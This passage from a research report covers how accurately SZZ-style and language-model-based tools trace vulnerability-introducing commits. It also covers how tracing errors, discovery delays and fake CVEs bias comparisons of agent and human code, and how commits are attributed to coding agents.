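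| Variant | Bao set: precision | Recall | F1 | New sample: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| L-SZZ | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| V-SZZ | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| RS-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| VF-SZZ | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

On the new sample, V-SZZ missed 70% of the introducing commits, and 86% of the commits it returned were wrong. Hinrichs and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to the fixes that Bao and colleagues had left out, which either delete many lines or delete none. For example, the fix for CVE-2015-5175 in Apache CXF Fediz deleted more than 600 lines, mostly because it removed a whole file. B-SZZ returned 12 commits for that fix, and only one was right.

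Requiring several variants to agree raises precision but lowers recall. The best group of four had a precision of 0.75 on the new sample and found 6% of the introducing commits. A random forest (a standard machine-learning classifier) trained on which of the 12 variants had returned each commit did better, with a precision of 0.81, but still found fewer than 43% of the introducing commits.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 tools on the related task of listing the releases that a vulnerability affects. VCCFinder did best, producing a complete and correct list for 44.9% of vulnerabilities, compared with 41.5% for V-SZZ. They then examined 100 cases to see where tracing failed. The usual rules for choosing which lines to trace gave the wrong lines in 49 cases. In 30 cases, the introducing commit was more than one step back in the history. V-SZZ, which can take several steps, went back too far in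 16 cases and stopped too early in 12.

VCCFinder comes first here, though its search rule has the lowest precision in the table, because the two studies tested it differently. Chen and colleagues used the full method, which picks the commit that blame returns most often, while Hinrichs and colleagues counted every candidate, about 12 per vulnerability.

A variant that works for ordinary bugs can also do poorly on vulnerabilities. R-SZZ returns only the latest candidate. On C code from the developer-informed dataset, it has the highest F1 of the older variants, about 0.6 in two tests. On the two sets of Java vulnerabilities, it scores 0.38 and 0.14. This fits Bao and colleagues' finding that vulnerabilities often predate the last change to a line.

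### Tracers built on language models

LLM4SZZ, published in 2025, adds a language model to ordinary blame. According to Risse and Böhme, the model can rank the statements in the fix by how likely they are to be faulty, and the tool then traces the top ones. Alternatively, the model can read each candidate commit together with information about the fix and judge whether that commit introduced the bug. LLM4SZZ chose the wrong lines in 28 of Chen and colleagues' 100 cases, compared with 49 for the usual rules. But it goes back only one step, so it can't reach an older commit.

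*MAS-SZZ* (2026) divides the tracing among several model-driven agents. One summarizes the cause of the vulnerability from the CVE description and the fix, and another checks the summary against that evidence. Other agents discard unrelated parts of the fix and choose a line to trace. The last agent follows that line back through earlier commits, checking each one, and stops at the first one where it doesn't find the vulnerability.

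CVE-2018-1322, in the identity-management program Apache Syncope, shows the difference this makes. Attackers could work out users' security answers by searching and sorting on them, because a list of fields excluded from searches was incomplete. The fix touched five files, but only the change to that list fixed the vulnerability. Two earlier commits had edited the list without adding the missing fields. V-SZZ stops at one of them because the line's text before that commit looks too different to count as an older version. MAS-SZZ continues to the commit that created the list.

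The MAS-SZZ paper compares F1 on three sets of vulnerabilities, counting introducing commits.

| Tracer | Bao set, C/C++ (100) | Bao set, Java (69) | Hinrichs sample, Java (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| V-SZZ | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| MAS-SZZ | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints the formulas for precision and recall the wrong way round, but F1 is the same either way.)

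MAS-SZZ's lead on the Bao sets is too small to mean much. It was tested with eight language models on these same three sets, and the comparison uses the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.1, it scores 0.71, 0.54 and 0.37, and no longer beats V-SZZ on either Bao set. It keeps its large lead on the Hinrichs sample, but even there, an F1 of 0.38 means that most of the commits it returns are wrong and that it misses more than half of the right ones.

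*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AgentSZZ, in which a single agent can investigate the repository for up to 15 turns. The agent can run blame, read commits, search the history for a word, and trace one function's changes over time. It can also search the whole codebase as it stood at a given commit, so it isn't limited to the file that the fix changed. Under its instructions, a commit that merely exposes an existing fault does not count as introducing it. In the earlier example of a web page that passes a visitor's text to an old `export(path)` function, this rule would point towards the function's author.

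Risse and Böhme found that a simpler design works about as well. They collect every earlier commit to the files that the fix changed, save them as text, and ask a general coding agent to find the one that introduced the vulnerability. The agent searches the candidates, which may number more than a thousand, for short strings taken from the fix or its message, typically about 21 characters long, and reads only the matches. One kernel fix added three lines, a null-pointer check for a particular function, and deleted none, so blame had no line to trace. The agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that had introduced it.

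Both groups tested their agents on ordinary bugs, with any mention of the answer removed from the commit messages. The table shows F1.

| Tracer | Tested by | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | Lyu and colleagues | 0.507 | 0.466 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| LLM4SZZ | Lyu and colleagues | 0.588 | 0.663 | 0.587 | 0.482 |
| AgentSZZ | Lyu and colleagues | 0.748 | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.556 |
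| B-SZZ | Risse and Böhme | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| LLM4SZZ | Risse and Böhme | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Simple agent | Risse and Böhme | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

B-SZZ scores 0.401 in Lyu and colleagues' test and 0.57 in Risse and Böhme's, on nearly the same set of Java fixes. Lyu and colleagues pool all the returned commits, while Risse and Böhme average over fixes, so a few fixes with very many candidates lower the score much more in the first test. A difference of a few points between the two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Both agents clearly beat LLM4SZZ in the same test.

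Old commits and their labels may be in a language model's training data. To check whether this affected the results, Risse and Böhme collected 100 kernel fixes from September 2025 to January 2026, after the model they used was trained. The simple agent scored 0.82 on these, and 0.86 with a different model and agent program, so memorized answers don't explain its success. MAS-SZZ has not been tested on recent vulnerabilities in this way.

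The agents improve accuracy most in the cases that git blame handles worst. When a fix only adds lines, AgentSZZ finds 64% of the introducing commits and LLM4SZZ finds 41%. When the introducing commit is outside the history of the fixed files, the figures are 37% and 14%. The remaining errors are hard to filter out because AgentSZZ often reports high confidence in them, as it did for 40 of 50 sampled wrong answers. The most common mistake in that sample was choosing a plausible commit close to the right one.

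### Matching the vulnerable statements

*Accurate Identification of the Vulnerability-Introducing Commit based on Differential Analysis*, presented by Guo and He at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes VicDiff, a tool that uses no language model. VicDiff identifies which statements together make the code vulnerable and looks for the oldest version that contains them all, rather than checking who last changed a line.

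VicDiff first discards comments, blank lines, variable declarations and some kinds of refactoring. It then compares the program's possible paths of execution before and after the fix, and classifies each changed statement as added, removed or modified in one of five ways. The class determines which statements VicDiff looks for. If the fix removed a statement, it looks for that statement, and if the fix added one, it looks for the nearest earlier statement that sets the same variable and the nearest later one that uses it.

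In the web shop, the missing ownership check was fixed by adding lines between these two:

```
item = db.get(item_id)
return show(item)
```

VicDiff would go back through earlier versions of the function for as long as both statements appear in this order. It would then treat the commit that created the oldest of those versions as the introducing commit.

VicDiff requires lines to match exactly, apart from spacing and comments, so an edit that doesn't change the code's behavior can make it stop tracing too early. In CVE-2016-10044, a developer had replaced a number with a named constant of the same value. The code was just as vulnerable before that edit, but the old line no longer matched, so VicDiff stopped there. It also searches only within a single function and cannot handle fixes that span several files.

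### Why one study reports 41% and another 95%

The MAS-SZZ paper states that LLM4SZZ achieves 40.7% accuracy on a curated set. Guo and He report 94.94% accuracy and 86.92% recall for VicDiff on a dataset of 6,920 CVEs. The two accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

Chen and colleagues found that LLM4SZZ gave exactly the right list of affected releases for 40.7% of 1,128 vulnerabilities. Under this measure, a list with even one missing release counts as wrong. When they scored each release separately, the same run had a precision of 80.4%, a recall of 65.7% and an F1 of 72.3%.

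Guo and He ran VicDiff on 6,920 CVEs, but the 94.94% is its precision on a random sample of 112 that they labelled by hand. They list 731 correct answers, 39 false alarms and 110 misses. VicDiff returns only one introducing commit per vulnerability, so these must be counts of vulnerable file versions. An answer that is one commit off would therefore lower the score only a little. The counts don't show how many of the 112 introducing commits VicDiff identified correctly.

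V-SZZ makes a useful yardstick because both groups tested it.

| Tool | Study | Exact list of releases | F1 per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4SZZ | Chen and colleagues | 40.7% | 72% |
| V-SZZ | Chen and colleagues | 41.5% | 77% |
| V-SZZ | Guo and He | | 74% |
| VicDiff | Guo and He | | 91% |

(The two F1 figures for Guo and He's study follow from their counts. Their versions are versions of a file, while Chen and colleagues' are releases.)

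Scoring by version instead of by complete list raises V-SZZ's score from 41.5% to 77% with no change in the tool. Its similar scores in the two studies suggest that the samples are about equally hard. VicDiff still leads V-SZZ by about 17 points on the same kernel vulnerabilities. Most of that lead comes from fewer false alarms (39 against 259), as VicDiff's recall is only slightly higher (87% against 83%).

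Guo and He also compared VicDiff with the US national vulnerability database, which lists affected versions for some CVEs. Of the 6,920 kernel vulnerabilities, 3,826 had no usable entry. VicDiff's results matched the database for 2,327 of the other 3,094, or 75%. Some of the mismatches will be errors in the database, which Guo and He describe as unreliable. But this comparison counts one answer per vulnerability, so 75% is probably a better guide than 94.94% to how often VicDiff finds the right commit.

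### How the choice of tracer changes a result

Most studies that rely on tracing use a single tracer and treat its output as correct. *The Ground Truth Effect*, by Cannavale, Iannone and colleagues, tested how much the choice of tracer matters for just-in-time vulnerability prediction. In this task, a model trained on past commits labelled by a tracer predicts whether a new commit introduces a vulnerability.

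One study compared eight SZZ variants on the same vulnerability fixes from seven Java projects. On average, both variants in a pair flagged only half of the commits that either one flagged as introducing a vulnerability. This overlap ranged from 29% to 89% across pairs.

Cannavale and colleagues then trained prediction models on each variant's labels, keeping the set of harmless commits the same. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. The median score was often above 0.5 with labels from B-SZZ, V-SZZ and two other variants, but close to 0 with labels from L-SZZ or R-SZZ. A researcher could therefore conclude that prediction works or that it fails, depending on the variant used. The choice of variant had a statistically significant effect for three of the seven types of model.

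These scores don't show which tracer is right. Cannavale and colleagues had no hand-checked labels, so they tested each model against labels from the same variant that had labelled its training data. A tracer that makes consistent mistakes could do well on this test. L-SZZ, which produced useless models here, had the highest precision of any single variant on the Bao set in Hinrichs and colleagues' study. It also returns very few commits, which may have left the models too little to learn from.

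The choice of tracer also affects a comparison of agents and people, because each tracer would identify a different set of commits as having introduced vulnerabilities. Running several tracers would show how much the ratio between the two groups' rates depends on that choice. Because the tracers fail on many of the same vulnerabilities, researchers would also need to check a random sample by hand, including vulnerabilities for which every tracer returned nothing.

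## How tracing errors and undiscovered vulnerabilities distort the comparison

Even the better tracing methods identify the wrong commit for many vulnerabilities. These errors distort a comparison of agents and people only when an agent wrote the blamed commit and a person wrote the one that introduced the vulnerability, or the reverse.

### One tracer, two opposite conclusions

Suppose agents make 20% of a project's commits and introduce 30 of its 100 vulnerabilities, while people make 80% of the commits and introduce 70. The true rate ratio per commit is

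(30 / 20) / (70 / 80) = 1.5 / 0.875 = 1.71

A tracer finds the right commit for 60% of the vulnerabilities in each group. It correctly blames agents for 18 and people for 42, and gets the other 40 wrong. If the wrong blame falls on commits at random, agents receive 20% of it, or 8 vulnerabilities, because they made 20% of the commits. Their total is then 26, and the ratio appears as

(26 / 20) / (74 / 80) = 1.3 / 0.925 = 1.41

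If the wrong blame always falls on older commits, from before the project used agents, people receive all 40. The agents' total stays at 18, and the ratio appears as

(18 / 20) / (82 / 80) = 0.9 / 1.025 = 0.88

Agents now look safer than people, although they are really 1.71 times as likely to introduce a vulnerability.

One-sided blame puts fewer vulnerabilities in the wrong group than random blame, but its errors all go in the same direction. With random blame, an average of 9.6 of the agents' vulnerabilities move to people and 5.6 of the people's move to agents. These 15.2 errors partly cancel, leaving a net shift of 4 from agents to people. With one-sided blame, only the agents' 12 mistraced vulnerabilities are in the wrong group, so the net shift is 12.

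| Tracer is right | Wrong blame falls on | Agents' apparent share | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | | 30% | 1.71 |
| 60% of the time | Commits at random | 26% | 1.41 |
| 60% of the time | People only | 18% | 0.88 |
| 60% of the time | Agents only | 58% | 5.52 |
| 40% of the time | Commits at random | 24% | 1.26 |
| 80% of the time | People only | 24% | 1.26 |

The last two rows give the same ratio, although one tracer is right twice as often as the other. Random errors pull the ratio towards 1 but never past it, so they can hide a difference without reversing it.

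In general, if s is the agents' true share of vulnerabilities, p is the tracer's accuracy and w is the share of wrong blame that falls on agents, then

apparent share = p × s + (1 − p) × w

In the example, the apparent share is 0.18 + 0.4w. The conclusion reverses when w is below 5%, because the apparent share is then lower than the agents' 20% share of commits.

Researchers can undo the distortion if they know how often it occurs in each group. Let α be the share of agents' vulnerabilities that the tracer assigns to agents, and β the share of people's vulnerabilities that it assigns to agents. Then

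true share = (apparent share − β) / (α − β)

For the one-sided tracer, α is 0.6 and β is 0, so the true share is 0.18 / 0.6, or 30%. But α and β have to be estimated from vulnerabilities that someone has traced by hand, so the accuracy of the correction depends on that sample. If it contains 30 agent-introduced vulnerabilities and the tracer got 18 right, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.43 to 0.78. The corrected rate ratio could then be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.9, and that range doesn't account for chance variation in the main count.

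### Errors that can fall unequally

Some tracing methods never attribute a bug to a commit that is itself a fix. The original SZZ algorithm considers such commits, but the post *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, by swatiahuja1, warns that naive implementations exclude them. Agents made a disproportionate share of the fixes in the post's 28 repositories, so the exclusion favored agents. The post therefore also checks every result with B-SZZ. The post covers ordinary bugs, but the same exclusion would affect vulnerabilities.

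Excluding vulnerabilities introduced by fixes can distort the comparison substantially. Suppose 40% of agents' commits and 20% of people's are fixes, and every commit is equally likely to introduce a vulnerability. The exclusion then removes 40% of the agents' vulnerabilities and 20% of the people's. If fixes still count toward each group's total commits, the ratio of the agents' vulnerability rate to the people's appears to be 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, when it is really 1. Removing fixes from the totals too would bring the ratio back to 1 in this example, but the study would then cover only commits that aren't fixes.

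A comparison that excludes maintenance work would leave out many vulnerabilities. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects and found that developers mostly contributed to them during maintenance, such as when fixing bugs. The tracing had a precision of 68% in a hand-checked sample, so this finding is approximate.

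Tracing a line to its earliest version favours agents in projects that adopted them recently. If a project adopted agents in 2025, people wrote every earlier commit, so when V-SZZ wrongly traces a vulnerability to one of those commits, it can only shift blame from an agent to a person. Stopping too early has the opposite effect, because it can blame an agent for an older human mistake.

Which commit introduced a vulnerability can also depend on the definition. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes a Linux flaw, CVE-2017-18174, that a developer introduced in 2015. A cleanup removed it about a year later, without anyone labelling it as a security problem, and a new feature brought it back six months after that. The paper dates such flaws from their first introduction to measure how long users were at risk. In a study of authorship,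 the same rule would attribute the flaw only to the 2015 developer, not to whoever wrote the new feature.

Choosing the latest commit instead produces an error in the other direction. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this rule on 1,171 CVEs whose introducing commits were already known. It dated the introduction an average of 347 days too late, while the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities was 1,248 days. Their own method averages the dates of all candidates, giving more weight to commits that git blame returns more often. Its estimates were 117 days too early on average, but the error for a single CVE had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. Errors of this size can easily put a vulnerability on the wrong side of the date when a project started using agents.

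Reformatting can make agents look worse. If an agent renames variables across a whole project, one-step blame will attribute to it every flaw on the renamed lines. In the example with 100 vulnerabilities, suppose the tracer is perfect except that an agent's tidying has touched 10% of the vulnerable lines that people wrote. The tracer then attributes seven of people's vulnerabilities to agents, and the ratio rises from 1.71 to 2.35. One large tidying commit could cause this while hardly changing the agents' share of commits.

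Vulnerabilities that a tracer cannot follow at all also bias the comparison if they make up a larger share of one group's vulnerabilities than of the other's. Lyu and colleagues estimate that `git blame` cannot reach nearly a quarter of bug-introducing commits, for example because the fix only adds lines or is in another file. Agents might lose more vulnerabilities this way if they forget checks more often than people do, because fixes for missing checks often only add lines. If 40% of the agents' vulnerabilities were untraceable and 25% of the people's, the measured ratio would shrink by a fifth, from 1.71 to 1.37.

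Counting only commits from the months when agents and people were both active removes some of these errors. In the one-sided example, this would exclude the 40 wrong answers because they fall outside those months. That would leave 18 vulnerabilities for agents and 42 for people, the same proportion as the true 30 and 70, provided all 100 date from that period. Errors caused by reformatting would remain, because they misdate old human flaws to the period and assign them to agents.

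### How long vulnerabilities stay hidden

Even a perfect tracer could trace only vulnerabilities that someone has found, and finding them takes years. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured vulnerability lifetimes, from the first introducing commit to the last fixing commit, in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and PHP. They had 5,914 CVEs with known fixes and could date 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days (about four years), and the median was 1,078 days (about three years).

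The median lifetime of a vulnerability varies widely between projects. It was 585 days for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, 1,475 days for the network analyser Wireshark, and 3,236 days for the similar tool tcpdump. Iannone and colleagues, who studied more varied projects, found that half of their vulnerabilities lasted at least 511 days. Their tracer goes back only one step, so it probably dates some flaws too late and underestimates their lifetimes.

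The lifetimes in the 11 projects roughly follow an exponential distribution. This is the pattern that arises when every hidden flaw has the same chance of discovery each day, however old it is. If half of the flaws come to light within m years, the share found by age t is

share found = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

If vulnerabilities take a median of four years to find, close to Wireshark's median, 16% are found within one year (1 − 2^(−0.25)) and 58% within five years (1 − 2^(−1.25)).

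Suppose 10,000 five-year-old human commits and 10,000 one-year-old agent commits each introduced 100 vulnerabilities, so the true ratio of the agent rate to the human rate is 1. If people have found 58 of the vulnerabilities in the human code and 16 of those in the agent code, the measured ratio is 0.28, only because the agent code is newer. Even if agents introduced vulnerabilities at 1.71 times the human rate, the measured ratio would still be 0.47.

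The size of the bias depends on how quickly a project finds its flaws. The table applies the exponential formula to the published mean lifetimes and includes the worked example for comparison.

| | Found after one year | Found after five years | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 38% | 91% | 2.4-fold |
| All 11 projects | 22% | 70% | 3.3-fold |
| Linux | 19% | 65% | 3.4-fold |
| Four-year median | 16% | 58% | 3.6-fold |

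With very slow discovery, the bias approaches 5-fold, the ratio of the two ages.

True discovery times are probably longer than these figures because the lifetimes cover only flaws found and fixed by the time of the study, not those still undiscovered. A project's age also limits the lifetimes, since a five-year-old project cannot have a ten-year-old flaw. This limit may partly explain why the average lifetime of the fixed vulnerabilities rose by 43 days per year.

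The shorter observation period for agent code also makes it misleading to compare how quickly people find each group's known flaws. Every known flaw in the one-year-old agent code was found within a year. If the median time to discovery were four years for both groups, the flaws found so far would have an average lifetime of just under six months in the agent code and just over two years in the human code. Someone could conclude that agents' mistakes are easier to spot, although the chance of discovery is identical.

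### Giving both groups the same follow-up

The simplest correction is an equal follow-up window. The researcher picks a length, such as one year, drops any commit younger than that, and counts only the vulnerabilities found within that time after each remaining commit. In the example, a one-year window reduces the human total from 58 to 16 because the other 42 vulnerabilities were found later. Both groups now have 16, which gives the correct ratio of 1.

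The correction discards most of the data. With 16 vulnerabilities in each group, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 2.0, so the study could not rule out that agents introduce vulnerabilities half as often or twice as often as people.

Equal windows also need to cover the same calendar period. In the example, the human commits had their first year in 2022 and the agent commits in 2026. If new tools had tripled the rate of discovery by 2026, people would find 41 of the agents' 100 vulnerabilities in the first year, compared with 16 of the human ones, and the agents would look 2.5 times as bad. Comparing commits from the same months avoids this, but then all the code is young and few of its flaws are known.

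Survival analysis makes better use of the data, because it doesn't require every commit to have the same follow-up. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which divides time into short intervals and counts only the commits still under observation in each one:

share with no known flaw at age t = product over intervals up to t of (1 − flaws found / commits still observed)

Suppose there are 1,000 agent commits, half of them one year old and half two years old. In their first year, 10 are found to be vulnerable, 5 in each half. The share with no known flaw is then 1 − 10/1,000, or 0.990. Only the 495 remaining older commits have a second year of data, and 4 of them are found to be vulnerable in that year. The estimated share with no known flaw by the age of two is 0.990 × (1 − 4/495), or 0.982, so an estimated 1.8% of commits have a known flaw by then. Dividing all 14 flaws by 1,000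 would give 1.4%, because that method treats the younger commits as if they had already gone a second year with no flaw found.

Many published survival analyses of vulnerabilities don't measure how often vulnerabilities are introduced. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) both start from known vulnerabilities and estimate how long each one remains unfixed. A comparison of introduction rates has to follow every commit from the start, including the harmless ones. *Will It Survive?* (2026) comes closer to this design because it followed more than 200,000 units of code in 201 open-source projects from merging, with matched observation windows for agents and people. Its hazard ratio of 0.842 means that developers modified agent-written lines about 16% less often at a given age. The ratio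 covers modifications of any kind, so it doesn't show which group's code had more vulnerabilities.

### What equal follow-up cannot correct

Neither method can distinguish a group with few vulnerabilities from a group whose vulnerabilities are hard to find. Suppose 200 of 10,000 agent commits are vulnerable, with a median discovery time of 4 years, and 100 of 10,000 human commits are vulnerable, with a median discovery time of 1.8 years.

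| Age of the code | Known flaws, agents | Known flaws, humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 32 |
| 2 years | 59 | 54 |
| 10 years | 165 | 98 |

The agents introduce twice as many vulnerabilities as the human developers, but after one year the same number have been discovered in each group's code, and after two years chance could easily explain the difference. The gap becomes clear only as the count for human code levels off near 100. Code from the first widely used coding agents is still too recent for such a gap to be clear.

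Vulnerability lifetimes, which reflect how long flaws take to find, differed by type in the pooled data of Alexopoulos and colleagues. But within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, the differences were not statistically significant. The pooled result arose because projects with long lifetimes have a different mix of flaws from projects with short ones. This suggests that, in a comparison within one project, agents' flaws would not stay hidden longer just because they were of different types. The data don't show whether other differences, such as reviewers reading agent code more carefully, would affect how long flaws stay hidden.

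Tracing errors also affect survival analysis, which measures a vulnerability's lifetime from the commit that introduced it. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* warns that its introduction dates are approximations and that readers should treat the absolute lifetimes with caution. In a comparison of agents and people, tracing a vulnerability to the wrong commit can also attribute it to the wrong author.

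### Who is looking, and where

People search some code for vulnerabilities much harder than other code. The projects that Iannone and colleagues studied had an average of 3.3 CVEs each, while Alexopoulos and colleagues counted 2,781 for Chromium and 4,302 for the Linux kernel. Size explains part of the difference, but famous projects also attract more researchers. If agents write mostly in small, new repositories, people will find the vulnerabilities in their code more slowly. In the worked example, halving the rate of discovery would reduce the share of vulnerabilities found after one year from 16% to 8%.

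Discoveries also come in bursts, because a new tool or new attention to a neglected part of a program can expose many old flaws at once. Researchers testing the Linux kernel's USB drivers with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds programs large numbers of unusual inputs, reported one batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. Two of the flaws the fuzzer found had been in the code for more than 13 years.

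AI audits now produce similar bursts. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains that in one of them, a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave half-built data in place, which PHP would later use as if it were complete. A developer had noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but the fix stalled for months. AI-assisted research in August 2026 then showed how serious it was, according to *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026).

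In November the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws, one of which involved an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Tracing back from the second fix could well lead to the first, which a tracer that ignores fixing commits would discard. Audits can also find flaws in much older code. Calif's *MAD Bugs*, a series that pairs AI models with human experts, describes a flaw in PHP's `unserialize()` function that had been there for 21 years.

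These discoveries add to the human count because the code predates today's coding agents. A study that compares all known human vulnerabilities with all known agent ones would make human developers appear to get worse in 2026, although only the researchers' search effort had changed. Restricting the study to human and agent commits from the same months would remove most of these old flaws.

Agent code could instead receive more scrutiny than human code. If the two groups with 100 vulnerabilities each are both one year old, each has 16 known flaws. A company that distrusts its agents then audits only the agent code and finds half of the remaining 84. With a four-year median, that is equivalent to four more years of ordinary discovery. The agents now have 58 known vulnerabilities and the people have 16, so the agents appear to introduce 3.6 times as many, even though both groups write equally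 secure code.

PHP2Shell also shows that the date of discovery can be unclear. A study that ended in early 2026 would have counted no vulnerability, although a developer had noticed the problem in 2024. Dating discovery by the first bug report instead of the CVE would move it about two years earlier.

### Fixes without records and records without flaws

Besides the vulnerabilities that maintainers patch silently, some never get a CVE because maintainers fix them before the next release or aren't sure whether they affect security. Alexopoulos and colleagues offer both explanations for a set of more than 3,000 Linux bugs that were found with one fuzzer and fixed, most of which have no CVE. Counting CVEs therefore favours any group whose mistakes are found before release. If reviewers check agent code more closely in its first weeks, for instance, many of its flaws could be fixed without ever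 getting a CVE.

Vulnerabilities with a public record often can't be traced either. Iannone and colleagues could use only 3,663 of 142,546 CVEs (2.6%), mostly because the others had no link to a commit on GitHub. Alexopoulos and colleagues searched a few projects more thoroughly and found a fixing commit for about half of the CVEs, with 34% for Linux and 85% for the video software FFmpeg. If most of the agents' work were in a project like FFmpeg and most of the people's in one like Linux, this difference alone would make agents appear to introduce vulnerabilities about 2.5 times as often as people.

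Conversely, some records describe vulnerabilities that don't exist. In July 2026 somebody published 55 security advisories from a single GitHub account, many of them about the database program SQLite. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a report from the security company JFrog, concluded that 54 were fabricated, probably by a language model. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had 2,706 lines in the version concerned. Another attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers didn't add until a later version. Berger compiled the named versions and ran the supplied attacks, none of which caused a crash.

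The false records had nevertheless received CVE numbers, and the US national vulnerability database had rated some of them critical. MITRE, which assigns many CVEs for software it does not produce, withdrew the batch on 31 July. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most other organisations in its position work on an honour system and often lack the money or software to check a report themselves.

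How much a fake CVE distorts a comparison depends on the method and on the date of the data. A simple count of CVEs per project includes the fake one, which will mostly inflate the human total if the target is an old and well-known program. A study that requires a fixing commit will usually leave it out, because there was nothing to fix. But, as Berger warns, an AI system that automatically repairs reported flaws might patch an imaginary one. A tracer could then follow that patch back to a commit that introduced no flaw. As for the date, the SQLite records would appear as valid in a copy of the CVE list from 30 July but as rejected in a copy from August.

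## Deciding whether a person or an agent wrote the code

Once a tracer has identified a commit, researchers have to decide whether a person or an agent wrote it. Git's records can't prove authorship, because anyone can enter any name in a commit's author field or message. Researchers rely on traces that agents and their users leave, or on classifiers that infer authorship from the code itself.

### Traces in a commit

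Some agents have their own accounts. GitHub's Copilot agent commits as `copilot-swe-agent` and Devin as `devin-ai-integration`, and an exact match on such a name is almost never wrong. But many agents open pull requests from the account of the person who launched them. These include Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), so a search for bot accounts misses most of their work.

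These agents may still sign the commit message. Claude Code, for example, adds the co-author trailer `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>` to commits whose author field usually names a human. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author fields and trailers for agents' names and inspected 500 of the matches, all of which were correct. But a matching name can also belong to a person. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, 29 of 498 matched security advisories involved one of two people called Devin rather than the coding agent, and 28 of the 29 came from a single contributor to one repository.

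Other signatures are phrases in the commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code". Finding them depends on knowing the exact wording. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus searched a snapshot of public code for commits made with the coding platform Replit. Their first search, for "Generated by Replit", found four commits, only one of them genuine. When they added a second phrase that Replit uses, `Replit-Commit-Author:`, the count rose to 312,705.

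The open-source agent Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name in the author field. In an older snapshot, only four projects had an Aider configuration file, but a search for the suffix found 355 developers and 25,215 commits. Such a search misses developers who leave the suffix out.

All these traces are optional. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code has a setting that removes them. Some projects also instruct agents not to sign commits. Squashing a pull request can delete the trailers too, depending on how the project writes the new commit's message.

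### Traces in a project or a pull request

Many projects keep instructions for agents in files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. These files can reveal agents that aren't credited in commits, but they don't show which commits an agent wrote, or whether anyone used the agent at all. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found commits with an AI author or co-author in 3,392 (72%) of 4,738 projects with such files. Many other projects show signs of agent use but have no visible agent files. Among 128,018 GitHub projects, Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 12.08%, and traces of agents in commits but no agent files in another 11.51%. One reason is that developers can tell Git to ignore the files. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fifth of projects with agent files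 keep all of them out of their commits.

Pull requests can carry two more traces of an agent, labels and branch names. Codex starts its branch names with `codex/`, and many of its pull requests have a "codex" label. Both stay visible on GitHub after squashing erases the signatures in the commits. But a person can also name a branch `claude/fix-login`. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for other evidence of the agent in pull requests that they had detected by branch name alone. They found it for 98% of the `copilot/` branches and 95% of the `codex/` branches, but for only 49% of `cursor/` and 42% of `claude/`. The rest of the `cursor/` and `claude/` branches could be people's own, or agents' branches that a person continued by hand. The unconfirmed branches hardly affected the total in their data, which came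 from the repositories of prominent AI developers. The AI share of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 was 16.83% with those branches and 16.72% without them.

### A census with hand-checked labels

Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, for four types of trace. They then checked samples of the matches by hand to measure precision.

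| Type | Trace | Correct, October 2025 | Correct, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An account of the agent's own | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
| B | A signature in the message, including co-author trailers | 75.0% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| C | An agent's name in the author's name | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
| D | A configuration file | | 92.0% of 50 |

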